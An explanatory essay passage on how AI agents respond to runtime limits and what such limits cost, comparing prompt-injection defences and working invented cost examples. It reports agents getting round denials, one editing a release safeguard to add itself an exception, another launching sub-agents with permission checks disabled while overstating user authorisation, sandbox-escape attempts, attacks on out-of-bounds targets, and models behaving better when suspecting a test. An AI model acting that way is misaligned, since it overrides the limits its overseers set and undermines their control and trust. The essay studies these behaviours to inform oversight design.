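An agent that meets a limit can stop, look for a safer way to do the task, or try to get past the limit. Developers want it to look for a safer way, and it often finds one. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of Auto-review's denials. But the same persistence can lead an agent to bypass a limit, and it takes judgement to tell a safer alternative from a workaround.

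OpenAI tested this by starting each run just after Auto-review had denied a request. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the denial in 5 per cent of runs, nearly always by trying something very similar to the forbidden action. In 0.3 per cent of runs, Sol exploited a gap in the review's setup. GPT-6 Astra made no attempts in this test or in a slightly updated version, where Sol's rate was 7.3 per cent. OpenAI built the test after Astra's training had finished.

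Agents were much more persistent when the obstacle came from the workplace around them, such as a refused login or a content restriction, with the rates of 64 and 19 per cent given earlier. One possible reason is that an Auto-review denial includes an instruction not to try anything similar, whereas an agent that gets a bare error message has to work out whether it has hit a rule or a fault. This is only a guess, because the two tests differ in other respects, but a firm loses nothing by having its payment tool give a reason when it refuses.

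Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 5 in internal use found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions, all apparently meant to finish the user's task. This rate isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 5 per cent, because OpenAI counted only runs in which the agent had just met a denial, and most completions never meet one. If an agent gets seven denials in 10,000 actions, as in OpenAI's snapshot, and tries to get round 5 per cent of them, it does so in 0.0035 per cent of its actions. An agent can therefore have a very low overall rate and still regularly resist being stopped.

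One of the attempts that Anthropic describes began when a check wrongly blocked harmless work. An early version of Opus 5 worked out what had triggered the check and looked for a way to avoid it. A false alarm can therefore do more than delay work, because it gives the agent a reason to treat the check as a fault to be fixed. In September, Anthropic reported a similarly low rate for Claude Mythos 5.1. The cases included working around broken permission checks, sometimes while overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks disabled.

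Whether an agent can get around a runtime limit depends on the limit. Opus 5 once tried to reach the web from inside a sandbox and failed, because the sandbox didn't have the weakness it was looking for. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, a user wanted GPT-6 Astra to release an urgent change from an unreviewed version of the code, but a safeguard allowed releases only from the main version. Astra edited the safeguard to add an exception and then attempted the release. A safeguard that an agent can edit breaks a requirement Anderson's panel set in 1972, that programs be unable to alter the monitor that checks them.

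Such behaviour was rare in the simulation. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, although Astra searched for credentials more often. In 9.6 per cent of runs, Astra noted in its reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol, so some of its good conduct may have been due to suspecting a test. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had raised this possibility, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

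Clear wording also helps here. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was out of bounds, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. All the targets were simulated, and Astra often suspected this. Better instructions reduced the rate of attacks thirtyfold with very little effort, and actually closing the network connection would have prevented the attacks in the remaining two runs.

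These results weaken the claim that limits work whatever the model decides. The claim holds for a limit that has no gaps and that the agent can't alter, but most real limits have gaps. A well-trained agent is less likely to look for those gaps, so better training makes imperfect limits more effective for the firms that rely on them.

### What limits cost

A limit can cost a firm useful work, time and staff hours. Ji, Wang and colleagues measured the first two on the same model, GPT-4o. The attack rates below are averages over the benchmarks each system could run, and the tasks are the 97 ordinary ones in AgentDojo:

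| Defence | Attacks that worked | Ordinary tasks completed | Running time | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 80.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Progent, rules written by people | 0% | 72.2% | 0.8 times | About the same |
| Progent, rules written by a model | 4.6% | 77.3% | 3.3 times | 1.1 times |
| CaMeL, without hand-written policies | 4.8% | 59.8% | 3.5 times | 0.6 times |
| IsolateGPT | 0.1% | 37.1% | 2.7 times | 0.5 times |
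| Task Shield, in which models check each call | 0.4% | 83.5% | 3.5 times | 63 times |

Progent's hand-written rules stopped every attack, but they prevented the agent from completing eight of the 78 tasks it had completed undefended. They added no running time, because comparing a call with a list is nearly instant, but the evaluation didn't count the hours people spent writing them. The model-written rules saved that labour but took more than three times as long to run.

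Most of the defences that inspect calls had false alarm rates of about 10 per cent. Task Shield raised far more false alarms but lost no useful work, because it responds to a suspicious call by steering the agent back to the user's task instead of simply blocking the call. How a defence responds to an alarm may therefore matter more than how often it raises one. Task Shield also required models to process a very large amount of extra text, and it gives no guarantee because models do the checking.

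Developers accept some of these drawbacks too. OpenAI added monitoring to GPT-6 Astra that can stop activity that looks unauthorised. OpenAI warned, according to the technology site Notebookcheck, that these checks would sometimes slow, pause or end harmless work, including long-running jobs unrelated to security. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user can review the flagged action and continue. For companies that reach the model through their own software, the task stops. OpenAI conceded that this was more friction than it wanted. The monitor is a model, so it belongs with the second judges, but a fixed rule that ends a long job at the wrong moment wastes just as much work.

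Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how often it stops legitimate work and how much harm a mistake would do. Two invented cases lead to very different answers. In the first, the small firm holds every payment to a new or changed account until the bookkeeper has phoned the supplier. Suppose that 40 of its 1,000 payments a year go to such accounts, that two invoices a year carry a false account number which the assistant would otherwise pay, and that the bookkeeper catches 80 per cent of these false invoices.

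In the second, a programmer approves every action that a coding agent requests to take outside its sandbox. The numbers of requests and denials come from OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions. Suppose all seven requests that Auto-review denied were mistakes, the programmer would catch every one, and each would otherwise have taken 15 minutes to repair.

| | New accounts held, per year | Every outside action approved, per 10,000 actions |
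|---|---|---|
| Times the limit stops the agent | 40 | 720 |
| Staff time on those stops | 40 × 15 minutes at £30 an hour = £300 | 720 × 30 seconds at £40 an hour = £240 |
| Other costs | £300 to keep the register up to date, £50 in late fees | None counted |
| Total cost | £650 | £240 |
| Loss prevented | 2 × £1,840 × 80% = £2,944 | 7 × £10 = £70 |

The first limit saves more than four times its cost, and would still cover its cost if the firm received only one false account number every two years. The second saves less than a third of its cost, even if the programmer catches every mistake. People miss many mistakes, so in practice it would save even less.

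The second result would reverse if one of the seven mistakes destroyed a live customer database that nobody had backed up. Even then, the programmer would do better to require approval for actions that touch the database and let the agent fetch web pages unattended. Some limits hardly interrupt anyone. A soft delete would have saved the bookkeeping folder on Tuesday and used only some disk space, because it lets the agent keep working and postpones only the permanent deletion.
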